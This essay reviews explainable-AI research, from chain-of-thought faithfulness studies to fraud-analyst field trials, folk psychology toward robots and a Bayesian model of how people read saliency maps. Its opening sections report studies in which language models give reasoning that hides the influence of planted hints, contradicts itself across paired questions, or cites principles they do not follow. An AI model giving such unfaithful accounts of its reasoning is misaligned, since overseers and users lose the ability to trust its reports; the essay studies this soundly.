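Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes how researchers traced the computation inside Claude 3.5 Haiku as it added 36 and 59. One path estimated the rough size of the sum while another worked out the last digit. When the researchers asked the model how it had reached 95, it described the school method of carrying the 1. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic from text written by people but had to develop its own way of doing the calculation.

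In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) tested 12 reasoning models on 498 multiple-choice questions with added hints, such as an answer suggested by the user. When a hint changed a model's answer, Young checked whether the model's reasoning acknowledged the hint's influence. The acknowledgment rate ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% across models. For hints that appealed to the user's opinion, the overall rate was 53.9%.

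These percentages depend heavily on what counts as an acknowledgement. In *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026), Young scored the same 10,276 cases in three ways and got 69.7%, 74.4% and 82.6%. The method that gave the lowest figure counted an acknowledgement only if the hint played a real part in the stated reasoning. For one model, the gap between methods was 30.6 points, so even comparisons between models are unreliable.

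Unfaithful reasoning also appears without planted hints. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) asked models pairs of opposite questions. When asked whether a river in India is south of a salt flat in Argentina, Gemini 2.5 Flash answered no, reasoning correctly from their hemispheres. It also answered no when asked whether the salt flat is south of the river, this time saying that the comparison made no sense across continents. Among 4,834 pairs, the share showing such systematic contradictions ranged from 0.04% to 13%, depending on the model. The lowest figure is encouraging, but a model can answer consistently and still give reasoning that doesn't reflect how it reached its answers.

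People also struggle to tell which sentences in a model's reasoning affect later steps. Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, deleted single sentences from models' solutions to simple maths problems to see which deletions changed a later step. They then asked 80 people which of four sentences the step depended on. People were right 29% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Even when at least half of them chose the same sentence, that choice was right only 40% of the time. In one case the correct choice was "Hmm, let me break this down step by step." Deleting a sentence like that may change the order of the working without changing the conclusion, so the result doesn't show that readers would misjudge the reasons for the final answer.

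The best evidence for written explanations comes from Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. They had 18 models answer questions, for example about whether a patient has heart disease, and explain their answers. Other models then predicted what each model would say about a slightly different patient, with and without its explanation. Mayne and colleagues report the gain in accuracy as a share of the possible improvement. If a predictor is right 80% of the time without the explanation and 85% with it, the gain is 5 points out of a possible 20, or 25%.

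The gains ranged from 11% to 37%. A model's own explanations helped more than another model's explanations of the same answer, even when the other model was stronger, which suggests that models have some access to how they decide. But about 7% of the explanations from leading models misled all five predictors. In one case, GPT-5.2 let a car continue towards four men when swerving would have killed four women. It cited a principle of not taking active measures, but it swerved when the researchers swapped the men and women.

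Written reasoning therefore seems partly faithful, and how faithful may depend on the question. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) could read two large models' final answers from their internal activity well before the text revealed them, especially on easy questions. On hard questions, they found signs of genuine reasoning. A reader who sees only the text cannot easily tell the two cases apart. Repeating the question may not settle it, because the same model can give different answers and explanations on different runs (*From Plausible to Actionable*, 2026).

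### True to the model and clear to people

Psychologists can reply that if explanations exist to produce understanding, faithfulness isn't enough, because a faithful account that nobody understands doesn't explain anything. A complete list of a neural network's weights, for example, is perfectly faithful but useless to a loan applicant.

Jacovi and Goldberg came to a similar conclusion within months. In *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020), they examined text classifiers in which one part selects some of the words and a second part makes the decision from those words alone. Researchers had considered the selected words a faithful explanation because the second part received nothing else. But the first part could make the decision itself and signal it through its selection, for instance by choosing commas for one answer and full stops for the other. To test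 for this, Jacovi and Goldberg trained another program on only the positions of the selected words. For one classifier of film reviews, it reached 69% accuracy, against 50% by chance.

A user who sees highlighted words will assume that their meaning mattered, so an explanation can describe the model's process accurately and still leave the user with a false belief. Drawing on Miller's survey, Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that what people understand from an explanation must be faithful to the model. They still reject plausibility as a goal, because the user wants to understand a decision that may be wrong, and an explanation designed to convince makes that harder.

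The lender's formula can fully satisfy both demands. With a large network, faithfulness can rule out false statements but leaves many true ones, and psychology can help choose among them. Priority matters when the two conflict, as they do when Miller argues for sometimes preferring a convincing explanation to a likelier one. Faithfulness should come first there, because people can find an explanation persuasive without learning anything from it, and an applicant who acts on a false reason may be refused again.

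*Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026), a position paper by nearly fifty authors, proposes splitting the work into two lines of research, one on technical analysis of models and the other on systems adapted to particular groups of users. This lets each group of researchers do what it does best, but somebody still has to make sure that what users read agrees with what the analysts found.

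The prediction test used by Mayne and colleagues could help with this if people replaced the predictor models. Nobody would rate the explanation, so Jacovi and Goldberg's objection to human judgement wouldn't apply. If the explanation improved the models' predictions but not people's, it would contain useful information in a form people couldn't use. If it improved neither, clearer wording probably wouldn't help. The test would also need well-chosen cases. An explanation of COMPAS that wrongly cited race could still improve predictions, unless some cases changed a defendant's race but kept their age and criminal record the same.

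## The case for testing in the real setting over general principles

A lender could give its loan officers explanations that are faithful and easy to read, and the officers might still decide no better than before. The effect of the explanations depends on the officers' experience, the time they have for each application, what else is on their screens, and what each kind of mistake costs. Some researchers conclude that no general list of principles can predict what will help a particular person with a particular task, and that effort should therefore go into testing.

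### Three levels of evaluation

Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, complained that researchers largely relied on "you'll know it when you see it" to judge whether people could interpret a model. They proposed three levels of evaluation:

- Application-grounded: the intended users do their real task. Loan officers would decide on actual applications, with and without the explanations.
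- Human-grounded: people do a simplified task. Members of the public might choose the better of two explanations, predict the model's output, or say what change in the input would alter it.
- Functionally-grounded: nobody takes part. Researchers calculate a stand-in for quality, such as how few terms a model has. The deletion tests for heat maps belong here.

Tests with real users on real tasks give the most direct evidence, but they are slow and expensive, and Doshi-Velez and Kim see a use for all three levels of testing. Simplified tasks suit general questions, such as which explanations people understand best under time pressure. Calculated measures suit types of model that have already done well in tests with people, and methods that are not ready for such tests. Doshi-Velez and Kim argue that the test should match the claim, so researchers who say a method helps doctors should test it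 with doctors or on a closely related task.

Evaluations that use simplified tasks or no human participants are useful for design only if their results carry over to real work. Doshi-Velez and Kim left open the question of when they do.

### Proxy tasks and ratings

*Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) compared a proxy task, a convenient stand-in, with the decision it stood for. People recruited online looked at 24 photographs of meals. A simulated AI classified each meal by whether fat made up more than a certain share of its nutrients, and it got six wrong. Its explanations showed either four other meals it had classed as similar or a list of the ingredients it had detected.

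In the proxy experiment, 183 people saw the true answer and an explanation, and predicted what the AI would decide. In the other experiment, 102 people judged the fat content themselves. Of these, 65 received the AI's advice with each kind of explanation in turn. The rest received advice alone or no help.

| | Similar meals | Ingredients |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred by people predicting the AI | 62% | 38% |
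| Preferred by people making the decision | 37% | 63% |
| Correct decisions when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| Correct decisions when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |

The preferences reversed between the two tasks. People making the decision preferred the ingredient lists, even though they caught fewer of the AI's mistakes with them, so a designer who asked what they liked would have chosen the lists. Results from the proxy task would not have revealed this problem, because people correctly predicted the AI 64% of the time with either kind of explanation.

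A prediction test can therefore show that an explanation contains information about the model, but not that people will use that information when they make a decision. Buçinca and colleagues repeated both experiments and got the same main results, but their decision task was itself fairly artificial, with an invented AI and little at stake.

Buçinca and colleagues attribute the different results to people's tendency to avoid mental effort. Participants had to study the explanation to predict the AI's decision, but they could judge a plate of food while barely glancing at the explanation. This account is supported by a third study, in which 11 people made the same decisions in person while thinking aloud. Eight preferred the similar meals, as most people had in the proxy experiment. The researchers suspect that talking made them think harder. If so, thinking aloud, a standard way of studying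 users, changed how they behaved.

### The same fraud analysts, tested twice

Two studies at a large online retailer came much closer to real work. The retailer's model scores each payment's fraud risk from 0 to 1,000. The system approves payments below 500 and rejects those above 617, and human analysts review most of those in between.

In *How can I choose an explainer?* (2021), Jesus, Bento and colleagues had three professional analysts review 1,300 past payments. The analysts first worked from the payment details alone, then with the model's score as well, and finally with an explanation of that score generated by LIME, SHAP or TreeInterpreter, a method for models built from decision trees. Each explanation listed the six inputs that mattered most, in red if they raised the risk and green if they lowered it.

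*On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, 2022) describes a second study with the same three analysts and 500 payments in each condition. The new study kept the real fraud rate of 15%, whereas Jesus and colleagues had selected payments so that half were fraudulent. Analysts could now pass a doubtful payment to a senior colleague, as they can at work. The study also included two placebo conditions, in which the "explanation" listed random inputs or irrelevant ones, such as the seconds on the payment's timestamp.

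Amarasinghe and colleagues also measured how much money mistakes lost. By their estimates, refusing a genuine $100 payment costs the retailer $80 in lost sales and future custom, while accepting a fraudulent one costs $300. They expressed the total loss as a percentage of what perfect decisions would have earned. Accuracy counts both mistakes equally. It is also a poor measure when fraud is uncommon, since an analyst who approved everything would be right about 85% of the time, more often than the study's analysts were in any condition.

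| What analysts saw | Accuracy, 2021 | Seconds per payment, 2021 | Accuracy, 2022 | Seconds per payment, 2022 | Revenue lost, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment details | 62.0% | 59.5 | 76.6% | 79.2 | 9.5% |
| Details and score | 51.0% | 44.6 | 82.2% | 51.3 | 8.9% |
| With SHAP | 59.7% | 45.7 | 81.9% | 67.3 | 9.7% |
| With TreeInterpreter | 56.5% | 43.0 | 80.9% | 65.6 | 10.0% |
| With LIME | 58.6% | 50.3 | 83.2% | 57.7 | 11.6% |
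| With random inputs | – | – | 82.7% | 56.3 | 9.0% |
| With irrelevant inputs | – | – | 81.2% | 62.2 | 9.7% |

(The 2022 times include ten minutes for each payment passed to a senior colleague, so they are not comparable with the 2021 times.)

In the first study, the score made the analysts faster but less accurate, and the explanations seemed to recover some of the lost accuracy. In the second, the score made them both faster and more accurate. Adding explanations then slowed them down without improving their decisions, and placebo explanations did about as well as real ones. Amarasinghe and colleagues describe the first study's gain from explanations as statistically significant, but Jesus and colleagues report that it was not. The studies therefore conflict most clearly on the effect of the score. One possible reason is that the analysts expected far less fraud than there was in the first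 study, and so approved too many payments.

Explanations did make the analysts more confident in their decisions. They were sure of 24% of their decisions with the score alone and 36% with LIME. Losses were highest with LIME, though that difference could be due to chance. Practice might explain some of the added confidence, because the explanations came late in the experiment, but confidence fell again with the placebos, which came last. Apparently, the analysts could tell sensible explanations from nonsense, but the sensible ones did not improve their decisions.

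Both studies used only three analysts, too few to show much about how people differ. They tested only feature attributions, and only on payments for which the model's predictions were uncertain. The analysts also received no feedback during the experiment, although they do at work. With feedback, they might have learned to use the explanations better over time.

Together the studies make a good case for realistic tests, but they also reveal a problem with relying on tests alone. If changes in the set-up can reverse the effect of a score on the same three people, a result from this retailer may not hold at a bank. Somebody has to judge which differences between the two settings matter, and that takes some kind of theory.

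### Explanations inside an organisation

When Amarasinghe and colleagues interviewed them afterwards, the analysts asked for more context, such as how the highlighted inputs related to their team's past decisions. An explanation of the model can't supply that context. In *Explainable AI Reloaded*, Ehsan and Riedl (2024) argue that much of what people need to know lies outside the model, in the organisation that uses it.

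Ehsan and Riedl give the example of a software seller called Aziz, whose pricing tool recommends a price and lists the main factors behind it, such as sales targets and what other clients paid. Aziz offers that price and the client walks out. The explanation may have been accurate, but it left out that more than 65% of Aziz's colleagues had rejected the tool's recommendation and that a director had sold the product at a loss because of budget cuts during the pandemic. Ehsan and Riedl would add a record of who did what with earlier recommendations, when and why, which they call social transparency. Keeping this record requires no access to the model, so the approach would work even for a large language model that only its developer can inspect.

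The evidence for social transparency is still thin. Ehsan, Liao and colleagues interviewed 29 AI users and practitioners about an imagined scenario for *Expanding Explainability* (2021). They concluded that social transparency could "potentially" help people trust an AI system to the right degree, but Ehsan and Riedl later wrote that it had done so. Social transparency could also spread colleagues' mistakes, for example if most of a lender's officers unfairly reject young applicants and each officer sees what the others did. *Human-centered Explainable AI* (2020) outlines an experiment in which one group gets technical explanations and another also sees colleagues' views. However, the experiment would measure people's perceptions, which Buçinca and colleagues found to be a poor guide to performance.

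Sunny (2025), in *Trust in Transparency*, found a similar gap in a qualitative study of loan decisions. Explanations of the algorithm left out the social and economic context.

*Mind the Gap!* (Keenan and Sokol, 2023) takes the objection further, using the German sociologist Niklas Luhmann's theory of communication. Luhmann held that communication has three parts, and denied that it moves a message from one mind to another. Information is a selection from everything one could say, and utterance is the form that carries it. Understanding occurs when an observer separates the information from its form and gives it meaning. An XAI tool can supply only information and utterance. For the refused loan applicant, the information might be that they owe 2,000 too much, and the utterance might be a sentence in a letter.

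How people then interpret the sentence depends on the social system they work in as well as on their own minds. A loan officer may treat it as advice for the applicant, a lawyer as evidence that the lender gave the reasons the law requires, and an auditor as a claim to check against the records. Keenan and Sokol give the example of a doctor who reads a prediction on a medical device. How the doctor uses the prediction depends heavily on the protocols of the situation, so a test of the doctor's understanding would miss much of what determines the prediction's effect.

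This helps explain why a clear explanation can change nothing. If a hospital's rules require a scan whatever the model predicts, better wording won't alter the decision. But Keenan and Sokol's theory is very general and rests more on argument than on experiments, and it is hard to say what result would count against it. Designers can use it to ask how an organisation makes the decision now, who reviews it, and who may need to ask about it years later. They still need psychology for the wording, since an officer who misreads an explanation may pass the mistake on to the lawyer and the auditor.

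### How much the psychologists concede

The psychologists from the DARPA programme accept most of this. Mueller and colleagues concede that principles don't guarantee success, and warn that methods which have worked in some contexts are likely to fail in others. Under the heading "Work matters", they add that nobody can know in the abstract whether a particular algorithm or chart will support people's work.

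Hoffman and colleagues cite the nutrition experiments and both fraud studies, and they devote their last three principles to evaluation:

- Test on realistic tasks that are a genuine challenge. People have little reason to use or understand an AI system if they are always better at the task than it is.
- Test with representative users and involve domain experts throughout. Simplified tasks with non-experts may help early on, but the findings may not transfer.
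- Find out how users are reasoning, for example by asking afterwards, "Why do you think the AI system did that?" Interviews held after the decisions can't change them in the way that thinking aloud might.

They also raise part of the organisational objection themselves. They complain that much XAI research assumes one person doing one task, when people at work share tools, have conflicting goals and juggle several computer systems. People in different roles also need different explanations. Someone who trains users, for instance, needs to know how the system misleads people as much as how it works.

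### Can theory save tests?

The remaining disagreement is mainly about what designers should do before they test. Mueller and colleagues worry that evaluation comes too late to guide a design, and a hypothetical example supports their concern. Suppose a fraud team wants to compare four kinds of explanation, three ways of timing them and two screen layouts, which makes 24 designs. Jesus and colleagues chose 300 payments per explanation method to detect differences of about 15 percentage points. Detecting a 5-point difference takes roughly nine times as many, or 2,700, because the required sample grows with the square of the precision. The 24 designs would then need 64,800 reviews, which at a minute each is nine weeks of full-time work for three analysts. A more efficient experiment could reduce this work, as could a theory that ruled out 18 of the designs in advance.

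Psychological principles reduce the need for testing only if they rule out the right designs. In the fraud study, they could seem to predict either result. A psychologist could say the explanations were bound to fail, because bare feature attributions come near the bottom of the Self-Explanation Scorecard and the analysts got one with every payment, whether or not anything had surprised them. But Hoffman and colleagues also suggest that experts may need only a few main causes, which is roughly what six highlighted inputs provide, so success would have seemed predictable too. A fairer test would have psychologists and developers each rank the designs before a field trial. If the psychologists' ranking were no more accurate than the developers', the principles would not have made any tests unnecessary.

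The case for psychological principles is stronger in the nutrition experiments. If people avoid mental effort whenever they can, proxy tasks should be most misleading when using the explanation is optional. Designers can use this prediction to decide which proxy tasks to distrust, and researchers can test it.

Simulation is another way to screen designs. *A Case Study on Designing Evaluations of ML Explanations* (2023) describes simulated user studies of fraud detection, in which an algorithm takes the analyst's place. In these simulations, TreeInterpreter and SHAP did better than LIME, possibly because LIME highlighted the same input so often that it did little to separate fraudulent payments from legitimate ones. Real analysts also had the highest losses with LIME, but the difference was too uncertain to confirm the simulated result. An algorithm processes every explanation it receives,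 while a busy analyst may skip some.

Doshi-Velez and Kim would instead get general knowledge from the tests themselves. They imagine a table with a row for each real task, a column for each explanation method, and entries recording how well the method worked. An algorithm could look for hidden factors that make tasks alike and use them to predict which methods would suit a new task, much as a shop uses other customers' purchases to predict what a customer will like. They guess that these factors include time pressure, the user's expertise and the number of separate ideas in an explanation. These guesses are partly psychological, and Mueller and colleagues count Doshi-Velez and Kim among the researchers who want XAI to draw on the social and cognitive sciences. But every entry would require a field study, and the fraud research suggests that an entry can change with the details of the experiment.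 While most of the table is empty, designers have to guess which tests to run first, and psychological findings are a reasonable basis for those guesses.

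## Do findings about people explaining to people apply to machines?

Psychological findings can guide those guesses only if they still hold when people are trying to understand a machine. This is easy to accept for some findings, because the people studied weren't listening to someone explain his or her own behaviour. Pupils explained a text about blood circulation to themselves, people overrated their understanding of zippers and can openers, and Lombrozo's participants diagnosed aliens. A loan officer reading about a formula is in a fairly similar position.

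Research on how people explain what somebody did, which takes up a large part of Miller's survey, is harder to apply to machines. A friend who left a party early will explain that they wanted to catch the last train and thought it left at eleven. Findings about such explanations apply to machines only if people also interpret machines in terms of wants and beliefs, and if those terms fit the machine well enough to lead to correct predictions. There is much better evidence for the first condition than for the second.

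### Reasons and intentions

Miller relies on de Graaf and Malle for the first condition. Their 2017 paper, *How People Explain Action (and Autonomous Intelligent Systems Should Too)*, proposed that robots should explain their intentional actions by giving reasons, in terms of beliefs and desires. The proposal draws on Malle's theory that people explain an accident by its causes, but an intentional action by the agent's reasons for it.

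De Graaf and Malle have also compared how people judge humans and robots that do the same thing. *Are Large Language Models Aligned with People's Social Intuitions for Human-Robot Interactions?* (2024) describes one of these experiments, in which people rated how intentional, desirable and surprising various behaviours were. In one, a robot nurse looking after an ill boy brings him a big present. An observer could explain this in several ways:

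| Explanation | Kind |
|---|---|
| "It wanted to cheer him up." | A desire, stated openly with "wanted" |
| "To cheer him up." | The same desire, left implicit |
| "It thought he was lonely." | A belief |
| "Its programmers included gifts in its routine." | A background cause |

Only the last of these kinds of explanation avoids treating the robot as if it had a mind, and researchers who code explanations this way find the other kinds too. *The Influence of Human-like Appearance on Expected Robot Explanations* (2025) gives the example "The robot wants to look after the user's health." Thellman and de Graaf, in *The challenges of first- and second-order belief reasoning in explainable human-robot interaction*, cite a 2019 study by de Graaf and Malle as evidence that people spontaneously use the same explanatory tools for robots as for humans.

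*Folk-Psychological Interpretation of Human vs. Humanoid Robot Behavior*, by other researchers, reports similar results. People rated seven possible causes of matched behaviours by a human and a humanoid robot, and judged the causes equally plausible for both in 46 of 58 comparisons. In some of the remaining comparisons, people more readily attributed goals to the robot when the behaviour was bad and to the human when it was good.

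People also attribute purpose to machines that look nothing like people. Gyevnar, Droop and colleagues (2025), in *People Attribute Purpose to Autonomous Vehicles When Explaining Their Behavior*, showed 54 people short animations of traffic from above and asked them to explain what a blue car did. Half were told that the car was self-driving, and they referred to its mental states as often as the others did for an ordinary car. Another 382 people then rated the explanations. The best predictor of a high rating was how much an explanation seemed to concern the car's goals. Explanations written in answer to a question about counterfactuals were rated lower than those about purpose.

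This complicates the advice to use counterfactuals. Gyevnar and colleagues cite earlier experiments with a program that checked whether somebody was over the legal alcohol limit for driving, in which people found counterfactual explanations more satisfying than explanations that just named the cause. The results may differ because people see a car in traffic as an agent trying to get somewhere, while a check against a limit is only a rule. The lender's formula is much more like the alcohol program. The car comparison was also a little unfair to counterfactuals, because people had to name changes to the scene that would make the car act differently, and in some scenes they struggled to think of any. A high rating also doesn't mean that anyone understood the car better.

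People may also talk about a machine's wishes without meaning it literally. They take what the philosopher Daniel Dennett called the "intentional stance" when they predict a system's behaviour by treating it as if it had beliefs and desires. A chess player can do this with a chess program while knowing that it has neither. Datteri (2025), in *Folk Ontological Stances Towards Robots*, notes that de Graaf and Malle did not explicitly set out to establish what people believe about robots' minds. *Social Robots to Test Flexibility of Human Social Cognition*, a review, describes a brain-imaging study in which areas people use for thinking about other minds were active with a human partner but not with an artificial one. In another study it describes, people ascribed intentions to humans more often than to robots or computers.

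### Where human terms mislead

Some robots run on software that stores explicit goals and facts about the world. For such a robot, "it went to the kitchen because it wanted to wash up and believed there were dirty plates" can accurately describe the program's state. The lender's formula contains neither, so "the system thought you couldn't afford the loan" describes the worries of the people who chose its weights.

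A reader who takes that sentence literally will make wrong predictions. Suppose a clerk types an applicant's income as 300 instead of 30. With a debt of 12 and one missed payment, the score is 600 − 36 − 10 = 554, and the lender approves the loan. Anyone who thinks the system judges what people can afford would expect it to query the figure, as a human officer probably would, but someone who has seen the calculation would not expect this.

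Robots add what Thellman and de Graaf call the perceptual belief problem. Robots perceive the world differently from people, so people may not readily understand what a robot has and hasn't registered. For instance, a robot that measures distances with a laser may miss a glass door because the beam passes through it. This can make even simple predictions about a robot uncertain. In a standard test for children, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves, and Anne then moves the marble to a box. Children who understand false beliefs expect Sally to look in the basket. *Some Adults Fail the False-Belief Task When the Believer Is a Robot* (2020) reports that adults can get this wrong when a robot takes Sally's place, perhaps because they suspect the robot has some other way of tracking the marble.

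People can also credit a robot with too much insight. Thellman and de Graaf describe an experiment in which 155 people watched a video of someone distracting Pepper, a humanoid robot, and moving a ball from under one cup to another. Robots like this arguably cannot represent other people's intentions, but 19% of the participants explained Pepper's behaviour by saying it believed the person was deceiving it. These participants were also less willing to accept unfair offers from the robot in a negotiation, though people who credit robots with more insight may differ in other ways too. A later experiment, *Does the Robot Know It Is Being Distracted?* (Thellman, Koenders and colleagues, 2024), found an effect on what people said about the robot but not on how they played with it.

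An explanation can encourage such mistakes by leaving things out. *Diagnosing AI Explanation Methods with Folk Concepts of Behavior* (Jacovi, Bastings and colleagues, 2022) argues that people fill the gaps, often by imagining how a person would have acted. In its example, debris on a self-driving car's camera makes the software read a 20 km/h sign as a 50 km/h sign. Travelling at 50, the car hits an unseen bump, leaves the road and hits a wall. A complete account includes what the software registered (a limit of 50), what caused that reading (the sign, the camera and the debris), and what contributed to the crash independently of the software (the bump).

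Someone told only that the car was speeding may imagine a reckless driver and ask for a more cautious driving program, when in fact the camera needed cleaning. Jacovi and colleagues list three ways to reduce this danger. Designers can adapt the system to what people expect of it, explain what it can and cannot do, or discourage people from comparing it to a mind, as we do when we explain how planes fly. The lender can easily do the third by showing the calculation.

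Explaining a large neural network's decisions is harder, because the network may rely on features that people have no words for. Suppose an image recogniser tells two breeds of dog apart by a faint regularity in the fur that nobody has noticed. The explanation "It recognised the pointed ears" would be easy to understand but false. As with the horse, a heat map would leave people to guess which feature of the fur mattered.

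### A theory of how people read heat maps

Yang and colleagues offer an unusually exact account of how people make that guess. They presented it in 2022 at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference. People, they propose, go through three steps:

1. Before they see any explanation, they expect the AI to decide as they would.
2. They compare its saliency map with the map they would have drawn for each possible answer.
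3. They revise their prediction towards the answer whose map is more similar.

The revision follows Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence:

P(answer given map) = P(answer) × L(answer) ÷ the sum of P × L over all the answers

P(answer) is what people expect without the map. L(answer) is the likelihood that they would have drawn such a map for that answer, which depends on the similarity between the two maps:

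L(answer) = λ × e^(−λ × (1 − similarity))

We calculate the similarity by multiplying the two maps together pixel by pixel, adding up the results and dividing by the lengths of both maps. A map's length is the square root of the sum of its squared values. The similarity is 1 if the maps have the same pattern and 0 if they don't overlap. The number λ sets how quickly the likelihood falls as the maps become less similar. The exponential curve comes from the psychologist Roger Shepard's law of generalisation, according to which people extend what they know about one thing to another less as the two become less alike.

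Suppose a photograph shows a toaster with a long, feathery reflection on its side, and the AI might label it "toaster" or "quill". We can divide the picture into three regions: the slots, the reflection and the background. People asked to mark what makes it a toaster mark only the slots, which gives a map of (1, 0, 0). Asked to mark what could make the AI see a quill, they mark only the reflection, which gives (0, 1, 0). The AI's own map is (0.75, 1, 0), and its length is √(0.75² + 1²) = 1.25. Its similarity to the toaster map is therefore 0.75 ÷ 1.25 = 0.6, and to the quill map 1 ÷ 1.25 = 0.8. If people start out 70% sure of "toaster" and λ is 5, the calculation is as follows:

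| | Toaster | Quill |
|---|---|---|
| Expectation before the map, P | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| Similarity | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Likelihood, L | 5 × e^(−2) = 0.68 | 5 × e^(−1) = 1.84 |
| P × L | 0.47 | 0.55 |
| Prediction after the map | 46% | 54% |

The map moves people from expecting "toaster" to slightly favouring "quill". If the map had been equally similar to both drawings, they would have stayed at 70% for "toaster". If the AI had answered "quill" while relying mostly on the slots, its map would have made people more confident in the wrong prediction.

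Yang and colleagues tested the theory with 89 photographs, choosing their hypotheses before they collected the data. An image recogniser had labelled 30 correctly and 59 wrongly. 41 people predicted which of two labels the recogniser had given each photograph, and another 46 did so with the photograph's saliency map. Separate groups drew the maps, 65 people for the correct labels and 72 for the alternatives.

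Without the saliency maps, people chose the correct label in 73% of trials, although the recogniser had been wrong about most of the photographs. Seeing the maps improved people's predictions by about 14 percentage points when the recogniser was wrong and worsened them by about 3 when it was right. For 33 of the 89 photographs, people predicted less accurately with the map than without it. The theory reproduced this pattern, and its predictions correlated with people's answers at 0.86 across the photographs. Some of that fit comes from the starting expectations, which the researchers measured directly from the first group, so the comparison with those expectations alone is more informative. The full theory did significantly better than they did, and it also did better than versions with a cruder measure of similarity or a different curve.

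This is good evidence that people compare a heat map with what they would have marked themselves. The evidence that they treat an AI like another person is weaker, because nobody in the study predicted a person's answers. The instructions also called the recogniser a "robot", which may have encouraged people to picture an agent looking at the photograph. People may also have chosen the correct labels because they think AI systems are accurate, not because they expect a system to decide as they would. Testing photographs that most people label wrongly would separate these two explanations, because people who expect the AI to share their mistakes are projecting their own judgement onto it.

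Yang and colleagues expect the theory to help researchers choose which saliency maps to test, and designers could use it to predict which ones will mislead. But using it currently requires collecting drawings for every image. They also haven't tested the theory on tables or text, so it can't yet predict how a loan officer would read an attribution.

### Explanations in conversation

People have more reason to think of a chatbot as a person than the lender's formula behind a refusal letter, because a chatbot answers in ordinary sentences and can refer back to what they said earlier. Jacovi and colleagues cite a study by Ehsan and colleagues in which people with and without training in AI read human-like thinking into an AI system's behaviour, especially when the explanation was in natural language. Research on human conversation, including Grice's maxims, is therefore more relevant to a chatbot's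 explanations than to explanations given as charts.

Mathur and Desai (2026), in *Explanations as Dialogues*, argue that researchers should study the whole exchange instead of treating an explanation as a single output. In one of their scenarios, Margaret, a 72-year-old, uses an app to manage her medication, and it flags something for her to discuss with her doctor. She asks, "What did I say that worried you?" and gets a list that includes an average blood pressure of 142/91 and an adherence score of 61%. She reads it twice and doesn't mention it at her next appointment. In another scenario, a student gets the same kind of algebra problem wrong three times and receives the same explanation each time, although her real mistake is in choosing which term to isolate first.

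The information in both cases is accurate, but a person giving it would probably have noticed the confusion and tried something else. These scenarios are composites based on earlier research, so they show how explanations can fail but not how often. They do suggest that chatbots are especially well suited to the principle that explanation is never a one-off, since a chatbot can ask what the user found unclear.

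In a third scenario, David asks a travel assistant why it recommended a destination. It replies that he was travelling with a child and liked the outdoors, so it had prioritised family-friendly parks. He is satisfied, but he can't tell whether those details affected the recommendation or whether the assistant put the reason together afterwards. We normally assume that a person who gives a reason is trying to report the real one. A language model's stated reasons only partly reflect how it reached its answer, so David should be more careful with the assistant's reasons than with a person's. He could start several new chats without mentioning the child. If the assistant keeps recommending the same place, the child probably wasn't the reason.

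Arnold, Kasenberg and Scheutz (2021) had already argued that a robot's stated reasons should reflect how it actually makes decisions. This requirement is easy to forget when the goal is a natural conversation. Meske, Brenne and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging generative AI for human understanding*, propose "Explanatory AI", which would use language models to answer "Why does this make sense?", whereas existing methods answer "How did the algorithm decide?" If a system recommends changing a patient's dose, a nurse would get an explanation in terms of medical reasoning and the patient's circumstances, not a list of numbers for age and kidney function. The proposal draws on theories of explanation, fieldwork with six nursing staff in Germany and interviews with six AI experts.

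Meske and colleagues acknowledge that keeping such explanations faithful is an open problem. Suppose the system recommended a lower dose because of the patient's age, but the explanation cites weak kidneys because that is the usual medical reason. A nurse who knows the kidneys have recovered might then reject the recommendation for the wrong reason. A designer could reduce this risk by splitting the explanation into two parts, one on why a lower dose can make sense in general and another on which changes to the patient's record would alter the recommendation.

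### Which principles carry over

How well a principle transfers depends largely on what it requires of the machine:

| Finding about people | What has to be true of the machine | How well it transfers |
|---|---|---|
| They learn by explaining things to themselves, and they overrate their understanding | Nothing | Well |
| They ask why one thing happened rather than another | Somebody can find out what it would have done with a different input | Well for simple rules, less clearly for systems that people see as agents |
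| They pick out abnormal causes | What seems abnormal to people also affected the output | Uncertainly |
| They explain actions by beliefs and desires | It has something that works like beliefs and desires | Only for some systems |
| They assume that a speaker is giving the real reason | Its stated reasons are the ones that made the difference | Poorly so far |

An experiment could settle much of the uncertainty about reasons. Researchers would show all participants the same loan decisions, telling half that a human officer made them and the other half that software did. Within each half, some people would get reasons, such as "the lender judged that you could not afford the repayments", and others the calculation behind each decision. Everyone would then predict new decisions. Gyevnar and colleagues have already varied who people believed was driving, but they collected ratings, which can't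 show whether anyone's predictions improved.

If the reasons and the calculation each help people as much under the software label as under the human one, findings about human explainers probably apply to software too, at least for ordinary applications. Researchers should also ask the group told about software to predict cases like the mistyped income, where a human officer would behave differently. If people who got reasons do well on ordinary applications but expect the software to catch the typing error, designers should give reasons only for systems that have goals and show the calculation for all others.

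## Do explanations built on these principles help people decide?

A loan officer can understand the lender's formula perfectly and still decide badly, for instance by never questioning the data that go into it. Researchers who study whether explanations improve decisions therefore measure how often people are right with the system's advice, how often they accept its mistakes (called overreliance), and how well they do later without it. An explanation may improve one of these results without changing the others.

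### What explanations add to AI advice

Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, combined 33 studies in a meta-analysis. On average, people who received AI advice with an explanation scored 0.52 standard deviations higher than people who had no help, but only 0.09 higher than people who received the advice alone. Most of the benefit therefore comes from the advice. If scores follow a bell curve, about 54% of people given an explanation would do better than the average person given only the advice, compared with 50% if explanations had no effect.

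Even 0.09 may be too high, because studies with a higher risk of bias found larger benefits. Haag rated each study's risk by checking, for example, whether the researchers had assigned people to groups at random and reported everything they had planned to measure.

| Studies | Effect of adding explanations to AI advice |
|---|---|
| All | 0.09 |
| Low risk of bias | 0.05 |
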